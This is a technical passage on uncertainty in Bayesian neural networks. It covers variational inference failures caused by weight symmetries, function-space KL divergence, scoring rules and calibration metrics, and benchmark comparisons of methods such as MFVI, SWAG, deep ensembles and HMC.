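The approximation gives every function the same probability as the posterior does, so the divergence between functions is zero. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) points out that the numbers of orderings for each layer multiply in deeper networks. With four hidden layers of 50 units, a perfect approximation of this kind would be 594 nats from the posterior over weights.

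Farquhar and colleagues have good reason to study a single mode, because even an excellent approximation would look terrible against a reference that covered many orderings of the hidden units. But different modes can also represent different functions, and leaving those out loses real uncertainty.

With continuous symmetries, the approximation closer to the posterior can even make worse predictions. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model whose prediction f is the average of K weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves f unchanged. Each weight has a prior variance proportional to K, so the prior variance of f doesn't depend on the number of weights. It is 1 if each weight's variance is K.

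Take 100 weights and ten observations of f with a noise variance of 0.1. The exact posterior variance of f is 1/101, or about 0.0099. We can compare two approximations with independent weights, both centred on the exact posterior mean:

| Approximation | Variance of each weight | KL between weights | KL between functions | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ELBO | 50 | 32 nats | 23 nats | 0.5 |
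| Narrower Gaussians | 0.99 | 179 nats | 0 | 0.0099 |

The narrower approximation gives exactly the right predictions, but it is more than five times as far from the posterior over weights. MFVI therefore yields the wider one, whose predictive variance is about 50 times too large. With 10,000 weights, MFVI's variance for f would be 0.99, almost the same as under the prior.

Kurle and colleagues call the extra penalty for ignoring such a symmetry the invariance gap. For the narrower approximation, it grows by about 1.8 nats with each added weight. The data can improve the ELBO by only a limited amount, so with enough weights the penalty outweighs the narrower approximation's better fit. A distribution close to the prior avoids the penalty because it spreads over all the equivalent settings. Kurle and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why very wide mean-field networks can fail to learn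 from their data. They also show that each layer of a neural network has similar symmetries, but they can calculate the gap exactly only for the linear model.

This failure does not require a strong correlation between any two weights. In the example with 100 weights, the exact posterior correlation between any two is only about −0.01, but together these correlations determine f precisely. Examining weights in pairs can therefore miss an important dependence. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples from the posterior of a network with four hidden layers and found pairs of weights whose distributions looked much like the prior. The samples from their larger network still had a complex pattern of correlations, and they saw no sign that the network was unaffected by the data.

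### When one Gaussian covers two modes

Symmetry can also make the predictions themselves worse. Consider a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

Swapping the units changes their input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between these settings, both input weights are zero, and so is the output for every x. An approximation centred there would put its highest density on a function that doesn't fit the data.

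Variational inference can place a single Gaussian midway between two modes, although it is usually expected to fit one mode and miss the other. Gelberg and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, starting the fit at one of the two centres. When the centres were less than about 5 apart, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint and became wider than either component. It stayed with one mode only when the centres were farther apart.

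In a BNN, this would add uncertainty that comes from how the units are labelled, not from a lack of data. Gelberg and colleagues prove that equivalent modes can lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer, so the problem may get worse with width.

To remedy this, they average the approximation over every ordering of the units. For any given Gaussian, this changes the divergence from the posterior but leaves the predictions unchanged. Averaging helps during training because the modified objective no longer favours Gaussians that lie between equivalent modes. In their experiments, the method achieved a higher ELBO and better predictions than ordinary MFVI.

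### The same Gaussian with different predictions

Comparing weights can also fail to distinguish methods whose predictions differ greatly. Sampled Laplace and linearised Laplace draw weights from the same Gaussian, so the distance between their weight distributions is zero. Sampled Laplace runs the original network with those weights, while linearised Laplace uses a linear approximation of the network. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that sampled Laplace severely underfits and linearised Laplace doesn't. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the two methods use different functions to turn weights into predictions.

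The two-weight network from the first section, f(x) = w₁ · max(0, w₂x), shows how they diverge. The settings that give 6x for positive x form a curve, but a Gaussian can stretch only along a straight line. Along the tangent to the curve at (2, 3), the weights are (2 + 2t, 3 − 3t) and their product is 6(1 − t²). At t = 0.5 the weights are (3, 1.5), and the output falls to 4.5x. Linearised Laplace drops the t² term, so it still predicts 6x.

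If the data don't restrict movement along the curve, the Laplace Gaussian can be very wide in that direction. Many of its samples then lie far from the curve and fit the data badly. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* links this underfitting to a more general problem, that the Laplace approximation depends on how the modeller writes the function in terms of weights.

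### Wrong weights, nearly right predictions

So far, the mismatches have come from different weights giving the same function, but a mismatch is possible even when every weight setting gives a different function. In their talk, Foong and colleagues use a linear regression with 21 bump-shaped features, centred on the whole numbers from −10 to 10:

y(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(x − i)²)

Each weight had a standard Gaussian prior. MFVI was overconfident about the weights, as expected, but its predictions were quite accurate, including their higher uncertainty in a gap between data points.

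The overlap between neighbouring bumps helps explain this. If all the weights are 1, the function is about 1.8 almost everywhere between the outermost bumps. If they alternate between 1 and −1, neighbouring bumps largely cancel, and the function never gets above about 0.3 away from the ends. The data therefore constrain the alternating pattern much less, and it is more uncertain under the exact posterior. MFVI can't represent the correlations needed to capture this extra uncertainty, so it gives the pattern too little variance. This error is large in weight space but has little effect on predictions.

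The gap causes no trouble because each bump affects only nearby inputs. Weights whose bumps lie in the gap can stay uncertain without adding much variance at the data. ReLU units also affect distant inputs, which is why independent weights caused the opposite result in networks with one hidden layer.

Burt and colleagues' result implies that the KL divergence between functions exactly equals the divergence between weights in this regression, because every weight setting gives a different function. MFVI's predictions look accurate because a plot shows the mean and spread at each input separately. The divergence between functions also counts MFVI's errors in how values at different inputs vary together.

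### Why not measure KL between functions?

An obvious way to avoid the problems with comparing weights is to compute the KL divergence in function space. One definition takes a finite set of inputs and compares the joint distributions of the function's values at those inputs. The full divergence is the supremum of this quantity over all finite sets of inputs. It doesn't depend on how the units are ordered or how the weights are scaled.

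*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that when both distributions use the same network, the function-space divergence is finite if the weight-space divergence is. But Burt and colleagues prove that it is often infinite in other cases. It is infinite between two networks with one hidden ReLU layer if they have different widths and their weight distributions have densities. It is also infinite, in both directions, between almost any standard neural network and a Gaussian process with unlimited flexibility.

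The KL divergence between a distribution over straight lines and a flexible Gaussian process is infinite. If f(x) = a + bx, then f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) is always zero. Under the Gaussian process, this quantity may be extremely small, but the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. A neural network's outputs are similarly constrained when we evaluate it at more inputs than it has weights.

The full function-space divergence therefore can't be used to compare a finite network with its infinite-width limit, one of the main references in this field. The divergence would be infinite even if no practical test could distinguish their predictions. Testers can instead use the overconfidence ratio, or compare the distributions of noisy outcomes at a fixed, finite set of inputs.

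Training networks in function space also requires a different objective. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) replaces the usual divergence with a regularised one. In 2018, Shengyang Sun and colleagues proposed averaging the divergence over random finite sets of inputs instead of finding the upper limit. The average can be finite when the full divergence is infinite, but it may penalise departures from the prior too weakly.

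Burt and colleagues tested this approach on Bayesian linear regression, where they could calculate both the exact posterior and an approximation's divergence from it. In some tests, the approximation could be any Gaussian, including the exact posterior, so any remaining error came from the objective or its optimisation. All the approximate objectives overfitted to some extent. Changing the random inputs at every training step generally brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior. Estimating the divergence from samples, as Sun and colleagues did, tended to make the approximation worse, and left it much farther from the exact posterior on two of the real data sets, Boston house prices and concrete strength.

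## What do classification benchmarks reveal about uncertainty?

Nobody has computed an exact posterior, in weight space or in function space, for a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Benchmarks don't require one. They compare a trained model's predicted probabilities with the correct labels on examples it hasn't seen.

A big advantage of classification benchmarks is that they don't require an exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues had to leave out batch normalization and data augmentation for their HMC reference on CIFAR-10. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) kept both techniques when they trained BNNs on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and they treated the data set as five times its real size to account for augmentation. Exact inference is hard to define for such a model, but they could still measure how much probability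 it gave to the right labels of 50,000 other photographs.

Benchmarks can also test methods that have no prior or posterior, such as deep ensembles, and they score the predictions that users see. A hospital that uses a classifier to read scans needs probabilities that match its patients' outcomes, whether or not those probabilities came from good Bayesian inference.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose half the scans in a large test set show a tumour. One model assigns a probability of 90% to the answer it picks on every scan and is right 90% of the time. A second model picks the same answers but assigns them 99.9%. A third assigns 50% to each answer on every scan.

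Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the right one. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right class. The Brier score is an average squared error. For N test cases and K classes, it is:

Brier = (1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ (p(k|xₙ) − 1[yₙ = k])²

The term 1[yₙ = k] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The table also includes the expected calibration error (ECE), explained below. Lower is better for every score except accuracy.

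| Model | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% sure | 90% | 0.33 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Always 99.9% sure | 90% | 0.69 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0 |

The first two models have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, not on how high that probability is. Their NLLs differ because the loss on each mistake is 6.9 nats for the second model and only 2.3 for the first. The second model is hardly better than one that always predicts 50% when scored by NLL, but nearly as good as the first when scored by the Brier score.

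*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists weaknesses of both scores. NLL can overemphasize very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to them. If a rare event happens, a model that gave it a probability of 0.1% and one that gave it 0.001% get almost the same Brier score, but their NLLs are 6.9 and 11.5.

NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery analysed in a 2007 paper. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected NLL of 0.61 and an expected Brier score of 0.21. Raising the forecast to 90% worsens these to 0.76 and 0.25, and lowering it to 50% worsens them to 0.69 and 0.25. Absolute error is not a proper rule because it rewards overconfidence: its expected value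 is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

A wrong forecast raises the expected NLL above its minimum by the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the forecast, which is about 0.15 nats for the forecast of 90%. The ideal forecast under a proper scoring rule is therefore the distribution that generated the data, which may differ from the exact predictive distribution of a given model and prior.

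### Calibration error

To calculate ECE, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class. In each bin, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin s by its share of the N predictions:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

The second model in the table is 99.9% confident and 90% accurate, so its ECE is 0.099. The third has an ECE of zero because half the scans show tumours, but its forecasts don't help identify which ones. On ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes, a model that gave each class 0.1% would also have an ECE of zero and would be right about one photograph in a thousand. Ovadia and colleagues point out that ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, so trivial forecasts like these can get a perfect score.

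The Brier score avoids this problem because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate the cases. It has an exact decomposition:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the variance of the labels, which is 0.25 when half the scans show tumours. Resolution measures how much the frequency of tumours varies between scans with different forecasts. For the first two models, tumours appear in 90% of the scans they label as tumours and 10% of the rest. Both frequencies differ from the overall rate by 0.4, so the resolution is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. Reliability is the mean squared gap between the stated and observed frequencies. It is zero for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty and adding reliability gives their scores of 0.09 and 0.10. The third model is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, so it scores 0.25.

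ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that in a bin from 80% to 90%, half the predictions have a confidence of 81% and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 89% and are right 81% of the time. The errors cancel, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE.

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, a difference that would matter to a doctor using a model. On CIFAR-10, Osawa and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.082 for an ordinarily trained 18-layer network and 0.166 for the same network with MC dropout. Across their experiments, ordinary training with the Adam optimiser consistently made networks overconfident, while dropout usually made them underconfident.

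### A score for continuous outcomes

Studies of regression often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It compares F, the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, with a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

CRPS is a proper scoring rule, measured in the same units as the outcome. For a single-number forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a Gaussian with a mean of 14 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the temperature turns out to be 18. The CRPS is then 2.9 degrees and the NLL is 3.6. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the CRPS would be 3.7 degrees and the NLL 32. A few badly overconfident predictions can therefore dominate an average NLL, but they affect an average CRPS much less.

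### Corrupted photographs

A model may be well calibrated on test data that resemble its training data and still fail when conditions change. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested this on a large scale by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs. A distorted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the labels remain valid and the tester can compute all the usual scores. Accuracy normally falls as the distortion gets stronger, and the test measures whether confidence falls with it.

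One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. (This is unrelated to the temperature that some BNN methods apply to the posterior.) With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the top class has a probability of 88%. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers this to 73%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

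Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original photographs and on mildly distorted ones, but the ECE rose significantly with stronger distortion. A constant that corrects overconfidence on clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy under distortion and the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the original networks under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage probably didn't come from size alone.

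MFVI's results depended heavily on the data set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score by a wide margin when the researchers rotated or shifted the digits a lot. On a data set of 37 million online advertisements, it did so badly that they left it out of the plots, and they had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. They concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST didn't reflect their ranking on other data sets.

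### Images from outside the training classes

Out-of-distribution detection uses inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, might receive photographs of house numbers. No class is correct for these photographs, so accuracy, NLL and ECE don't apply. Testers check whether the model is more uncertain about them than about CIFAR-10 images. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get the same amount.

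The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that was 99.9% confident on every familiar image and 99% confident on every foreign one would have a perfect AUROC, even though it was almost certain about images that fit none of its classes.

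High entropy on foreign images isn't enough to show that a method estimates uncertainty well either. Osawa and colleagues found that MC dropout had high entropy on house numbers but also on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, which suggests too much noise everywhere. In Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, temperature scaling had the highest entropy of any method on house numbers but was poorly calibrated under strong distortion.

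Corruption tests compare a model's probabilities with known labels, but out-of-distribution detection has no target value for the model's uncertainty. It can show that a model becomes more uncertain on images of house numbers, but not whether the increase is the right size or how large it would be under exact inference.

### Ensembles and posteriors in newer comparisons

Deep ensembles did well in 2019, and so did some methods that estimate the posterior around a single network. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining the two would do better than either alone. They trained each network 30 times from different starting weights on four data sets: two of photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecular properties. They then fitted approximate posteriors around each trained network and built ensembles of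 up to 20 networks, with and without these posteriors.

The table gives each method's average rank among five methods, based on log-likelihood on ordinary test data, where 1 is best. It shows plain networks, a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

| Networks in the ensemble | Plain | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
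|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Adding a posterior to a single network clearly helped. With ten or more networks, the plain ensemble ranked best except on the molecule data, where some methods that combined an ensemble with posteriors were marginally better. The combined methods also did slightly better on out-of-distribution tests, but often had worse scores on ordinary data. The best method therefore depends on how many networks the user can train and how unusual the inputs will be.

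Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still gives deep ensembles top ratings for both calibration and out-of-distribution detection. But its ratings for ensembles, MC dropout and variational BNNs rely largely on the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, so they provide only weak independent confirmation of that study's findings. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several metrics, because calibration on ordinary data is a poor predictor of calibration on shifted data. They also recommend comparing methods using equal amounts of computation, since training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as training one.

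### The ImageNet comparison

In 2020, Farquhar and colleagues used ImageNet scores to argue that large networks lose little when their weights are treated as independent. They compiled the scores from two earlier papers rather than training the networks.

The first two methods, VOGN and Noisy K-FAC, come from Osawa and colleagues. VOGN is a form of MFVI whose updates closely resemble the Adam optimiser's, so it can use the same learning-rate schedules and other standard techniques. Noisy K-FAC is a variational method that allows correlations between the weights within a layer.

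The other pairs compare two versions of SWAG, a method introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019). SWAG continues training an already trained network at a high, constant learning rate and records how its weights change. The diagonal version keeps only the variance of each weight, while the low-rank version adds correlations between weights, estimated from the last few recorded sets of weights.

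| Network | Method | Weights | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Correlated | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | Diagonal SWAG | Independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | Low-rank SWAG | Correlated | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | Diagonal SWAG | Independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
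| ResNet-152 | Low-rank SWAG | Correlated | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues describe the scores within each pair as similar and conclude that correlations matter much less in large models and may not be worth the extra computation. They have a good case on accuracy, since the version with independent weights did as well or better every time.

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how well their confidence matches it. Both DenseNet versions were right on 78.6% of the photographs, but the ECE was more than twice as high for diagonal SWAG, which treats the weights as independent. Its ECE of 0.046 means that confidence and accuracy differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. If both versions were consistently overconfident, their average confidence was about 83% for diagonal SWAG and 81% for low-rank SWAG. The ResNet-152 pair shows a similar difference in ECE. The standard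 deviations over three runs round to zero for both pairs, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps.

How much these gaps matter depends on the use. A difference of two or three points in average confidence would hardly affect someone sorting holiday photographs. The gap in NLL is also small, at 0.03 nats for DenseNet, so the low-rank version gave the right class about 3% more probability (as a geometric average). Temperature scaling might also remove much of the calibration error, at least for ordinary photographs. The scores therefore support a practical case for independent weights, even though they don't show that the two versions have the same uncertainty.

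The ResNet-18 pair appears to favour independent weights more strongly, but it isn't a clean comparison. VOGN and Noisy K-FAC use different optimisers and trained for 90 and 60 epochs. Osawa and colleagues also found Noisy K-FAC time-consuming to tune and for that reason didn't compare it extensively. Their other results on the same network help separate the effect of the weight distribution from the rest of the training:

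| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.8% | 1.38 | 0.067 |
| Adam | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.064 |
| OGN (VOGN without weight uncertainty) | 65.8% | 1.60 | 0.128 |
| K-FAC (without weight uncertainty) | 66.6% | 1.49 | 0.158 |
| MC dropout | 65.6% | 1.43 | 0.012 |

Even without weight uncertainty, K-FAC's ECE was 0.030 higher than OGN's, so some of the 0.051 gap between Noisy K-FAC and VOGN may come from the optimisers rather than from how the methods treat correlations. Adding weight uncertainty did improve calibration for both methods, lowering their ECE.

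The result for SGD, the standard training method, is a bigger problem for the argument. SGD gives a single setting of the weights, so it has no epistemic uncertainty, yet its NLL was within 0.01 of VOGN's, a gap no larger than VOGN's standard deviation between runs. If a network with no posterior can match VOGN's NLL, a similar NLL can't show that two methods approximate the posterior equally well. SGD also beat Noisy K-FAC on all three scores.

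Dropout had the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy of the seven methods, and its NLL was worse than that of VOGN or SGD. Osawa and colleagues attribute its good calibration to excessive tuning of the dropout rate. Across the methods, accuracy ranged only from 65.6% to 67.8%, while ECE ranged from 0.012 to 0.158. Tuning and the choice of optimiser can therefore change ECE greatly with little effect on accuracy.

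Both members of each pair are also approximations, so if they score equally well, they may both be close to the posterior or both far from it. SWAG is a further complication because its Gaussian describes the path of an optimiser. Maddox and colleagues found that it matched the shape of the posterior remarkably well along the main directions of that path, at least for one network on CIFAR-100, but also that deep networks violate the assumptions of the theory behind it. Farquhar and colleagues themselves caution against relying too heavily on SWAG's distributions as evidence about the posterior.

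They ran two smaller comparisons of their own. On CIFAR-100, they found no observable difference in NLL between the two versions of SWAG in networks of varying depth. Even the shallowest network had more than two hidden layers, so this test couldn't show whether depth had closed a gap. On Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, variational inference with all correlations had a lower NLL than MFVI with one hidden layer, but the two matched in deeper networks. This result fits their claim about depth, but the networks had only four units per layer, which makes them far smaller than those the claim is meant for. The researchers also kept only the best ten of 100 training runs because training often failed in the deeper networks.

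### Do the rankings hold up?

A reported score comes from one training set and one random start. Two 2026 studies measured how much this matters when data are scarce. Both studied regression, using small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one synthetic and four real data sets. For each training-set size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each one and calculated the CRPS on a fixed test set. They fitted a statistical model in which a score is the sum of the method's true average, an effect of the training set shared by all methods, and noise whose size depends on the method. They used the model to calculate the probability that one method's true average is better than another's.

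On the synthetic data, the probability that MC dropout beats a deep ensemble was 0.014 with 30 training points and 1.000 with 50. The average scores also reverse, although the paper describes the reversal as invisible in them. The ensemble led by 0.223 to 0.240 with 30 points, and dropout led by 0.192 to 0.206 with 50. The table gives the probability that dropout is better on all five data sets.

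| Training points | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

Noise doesn't explain all of this. A change from 0.01 to 1.00 is strong evidence that which method is better depends on the amount of data. The value of 0.45 for Concrete means that the experiments couldn't separate the two methods there, even with 50 repetitions. In both cases, a ranking from one data set at one size would be a poor guide to other data sets or sizes.

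Even a near-certain ranking can be hard to reproduce. With 50 training points from the synthetic data, dropout led by 0.015 on average, but the scores varied so much that it would have only about a 72% chance of coming out ahead in a new experiment with one training set. Raising this chance to 80% required at least 200 training points.

In the second study, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues measured how far a single run can be from the average of 50 runs. The most extreme error came from Bayes by Backprop, a form of MFVI, on a protein data set where its training occasionally diverged. Otherwise, the largest errors typically came from networks that predict both a mean and a variance. For one such network, trained on 100 points from a data set of bicycle rentals in Seoul, only 5.9% of runs, or about three of the 50, fell within 10% of the average CRPS. With 20 points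 from a data set of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, almost no runs came that close. MC dropout was much steadier, with a typical error below 20% on both data sets.

More training data didn't always make scores more consistent. On Kin8nm, which simulates a robot arm, the single network's scores varied most with 500 training points, and only 14% of runs were within 10% of the average. The likely cause is that the training objective gives points with high predicted variance little influence on the predicted mean. With a modified objective that reduces this effect, the variation fell steadily as the training set grew.

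These results don't carry over directly to ImageNet. The training sets had between 10 and 2,000 points, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million, and the same researchers saw no such peaks in variation when they repeated the experiment on four classification data sets. Over three runs on ImageNet, VOGN's standard deviation was only 0.26 percentage points for accuracy and 0.001 for ECE. Noisy K-FAC's results include no measure of spread. At that scale, unequal tuning is probably a greater threat to the comparison than variation between runs.

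## Can a poor approximation score better than the exact posterior?

It can, and a single test input is enough to show how. Suppose the true function equals 0 at some input, and observations there have noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. Two models both predict a mean of 0. The first gives its prediction a standard deviation of 0.5, which covers only the noise. The second uses exact inference in a very flexible model, whose candidate functions disagree at this input, and gives 1.5. If a Gaussian prediction has standard deviation s and the right mean, its expected log-likelihood is:

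−½ ln(2πs²) − σ²/(2s²)

This comes to −0.73 nats for the first model and −1.38 for the second. The overconfident model scores better because its mean happens to be right.

If the mean is wrong by b, σ² + b² replaces σ² in the formula. The two models tie when b is about 0.6. When b is 2, the first scores −8.73 and the second −2.27. Leaving out epistemic uncertainty therefore raises the score where the model's mean is accurate and lowers it, often by much more, where the mean is far off.

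### Ten methods on two data sets

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found both outcomes in trained networks. They compared ten methods with HMC on regression problems with one input, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. They ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run that scored best on validation data.

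The first data set follows a cubic curve, y = 0.1x³, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Its training inputs lie between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, and about a quarter of the 200 test inputs fall between −1 and 1, where there is no training data. The second follows a wavier curve, y = −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. Only two of its 82 training inputs lie between −2 and 2, where about a third of the test inputs fall.

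The table gives the average test log-likelihood and the average width of the 95% prediction intervals. Noise alone would give widths of 1.96 on the cubic data and 0.78 on the wavy data.

| Method | Cubic: score | Cubic: width | Wavy: score | Wavy: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 1.79 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 1.50 |
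| Stochastic-gradient Langevin (SGLD) | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 1.37 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | −0.30 | 2.04 | −13.85 | 0.92 |
| MC dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 1.64 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | −0.34 | 2.45 | −26.69 | 1.47 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | −0.34 | 2.31 | −12.55 | 1.21 |
| Bayes by Backprop (MFVI) | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 1.67 |
| Black-box α-divergence | −0.48 | 3.21 | −5.41 | 6.57 |
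| Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 2.62 |

On the cubic data, seven of the ten methods scored better than HMC. The prior allows many functions in the gap, so HMC's predictions are very uncertain there. But the true curve stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in the gap, so almost any smooth line across it predicts the curve well. Probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances through the network instead of sampling weights, got the best score. Its mean prediction was almost the same as HMC's, but its intervals were barely wider than the noise. SGHMC got the worst score, although Yao and colleagues judged its predictions the most similar to HMC's.

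These scores are on a different scale from those in the opening example. HMC's root-mean-square error was 0.18, far too low for test targets with noise of standard deviation 0.5, so the targets must have been nearly noise-free. A model that assumes that much noise can score at most −0.23 on noise-free targets. Probabilistic backpropagation came close to that limit because it had almost no epistemic uncertainty.

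On the wavy data, similarly narrow intervals scored very badly. Between −2 and 2 the curve rises to about 0.3 and then falls to −2.4, and two training points aren't enough to determine that shape. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 2 lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats. Probabilistic backpropagation fell from first place to last, although its intervals were close to the width of the noise on both data sets. MFVI also did very badly, while HMC beat every method except SGHMC.

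The scores still weren't a perfect guide on the wavy data. Yao and colleagues point out that black-box α-divergence, a variational method that replaces the usual KL divergence, scored better than the ensemble even though its root-mean-square error was about twice as large (1.86 against 0.90). It avoided heavy penalties because its intervals were very wide. SGHMC's small lead over HMC was well within the reported variation, and even HMC's 95% intervals contained only 86% of the test points.

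Average interval width can also mislead. On the cubic data, MFVI's intervals were slightly wider on average than HMC's, yet Yao and colleagues describe its uncertainty as too low where there were no data. These can both be true if the intervals were too wide at the data and too narrow in the gap, a pattern Foong and colleagues found.

Two classification tasks showed a similar contrast. In the first, the classes formed two well-separated clusters, and every method had perfect accuracy. HMC's log-likelihood was −0.02, and three overconfident methods scored slightly higher, at 0.00 after rounding. In the second, the training data covered only half of each cluster, but the test data covered all of it. HMC scored −0.34, while the matrix-variate Gaussian, which models correlations between weights, scored −2.36 despite having the highest accuracy.

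### When a score measures fidelity

The two data sets differ in how well the exact predictive describes the data. Let P be the distribution that generates the test outcomes, p the exact predictive and q an approximation. The exact predictive's expected lead in log-likelihood is:

E[log p − log q] = KL(P ‖ q) − KL(P ‖ p)

If p equals P, the last term is zero and the exact predictive's lead is KL(p ‖ q), which measures how far q is from p. No approximation can then score better than the exact predictive on average. If p is far from P, an approximation can score better by being closer to P, even if it is far from p.

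In the opening example, the predictive standard deviation of 1.5 comes from a noise variance of 0.25 plus an epistemic variance of 2. Suppose this is accurate, so the true function does vary around the mean with a variance of 2. Averaged over the possible functions, the exact predictive distribution then scores −1.82 and the overconfident one −4.73.

But a data set comes from only one true function. About a third of the time, that function passes within 0.6 of the predicted mean at this input, and the overconfident model scores better even though the exact posterior is right. Collecting more test observations at the same input doesn't help, because they all come from the same function. A fair test of epistemic uncertainty needs many functions, or at least many separate gaps.

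Yao and colleagues therefore recommend separating the choice of model from the quality of inference. They designed the wavy data so that HMC's predictions would be well calibrated, which makes scores a reasonable substitute for fidelity to the exact posterior. This is possible on a small problem where HMC works, but someone testing a large image classifier lacks the reference needed to check whether the exact predictive distribution suits the data.

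### Choosing an approximation by its score

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) shows that worse inference can produce a higher test log-likelihood, even in ordinary linear regression. Researchers often treat a higher test log-likelihood as evidence of better inference.

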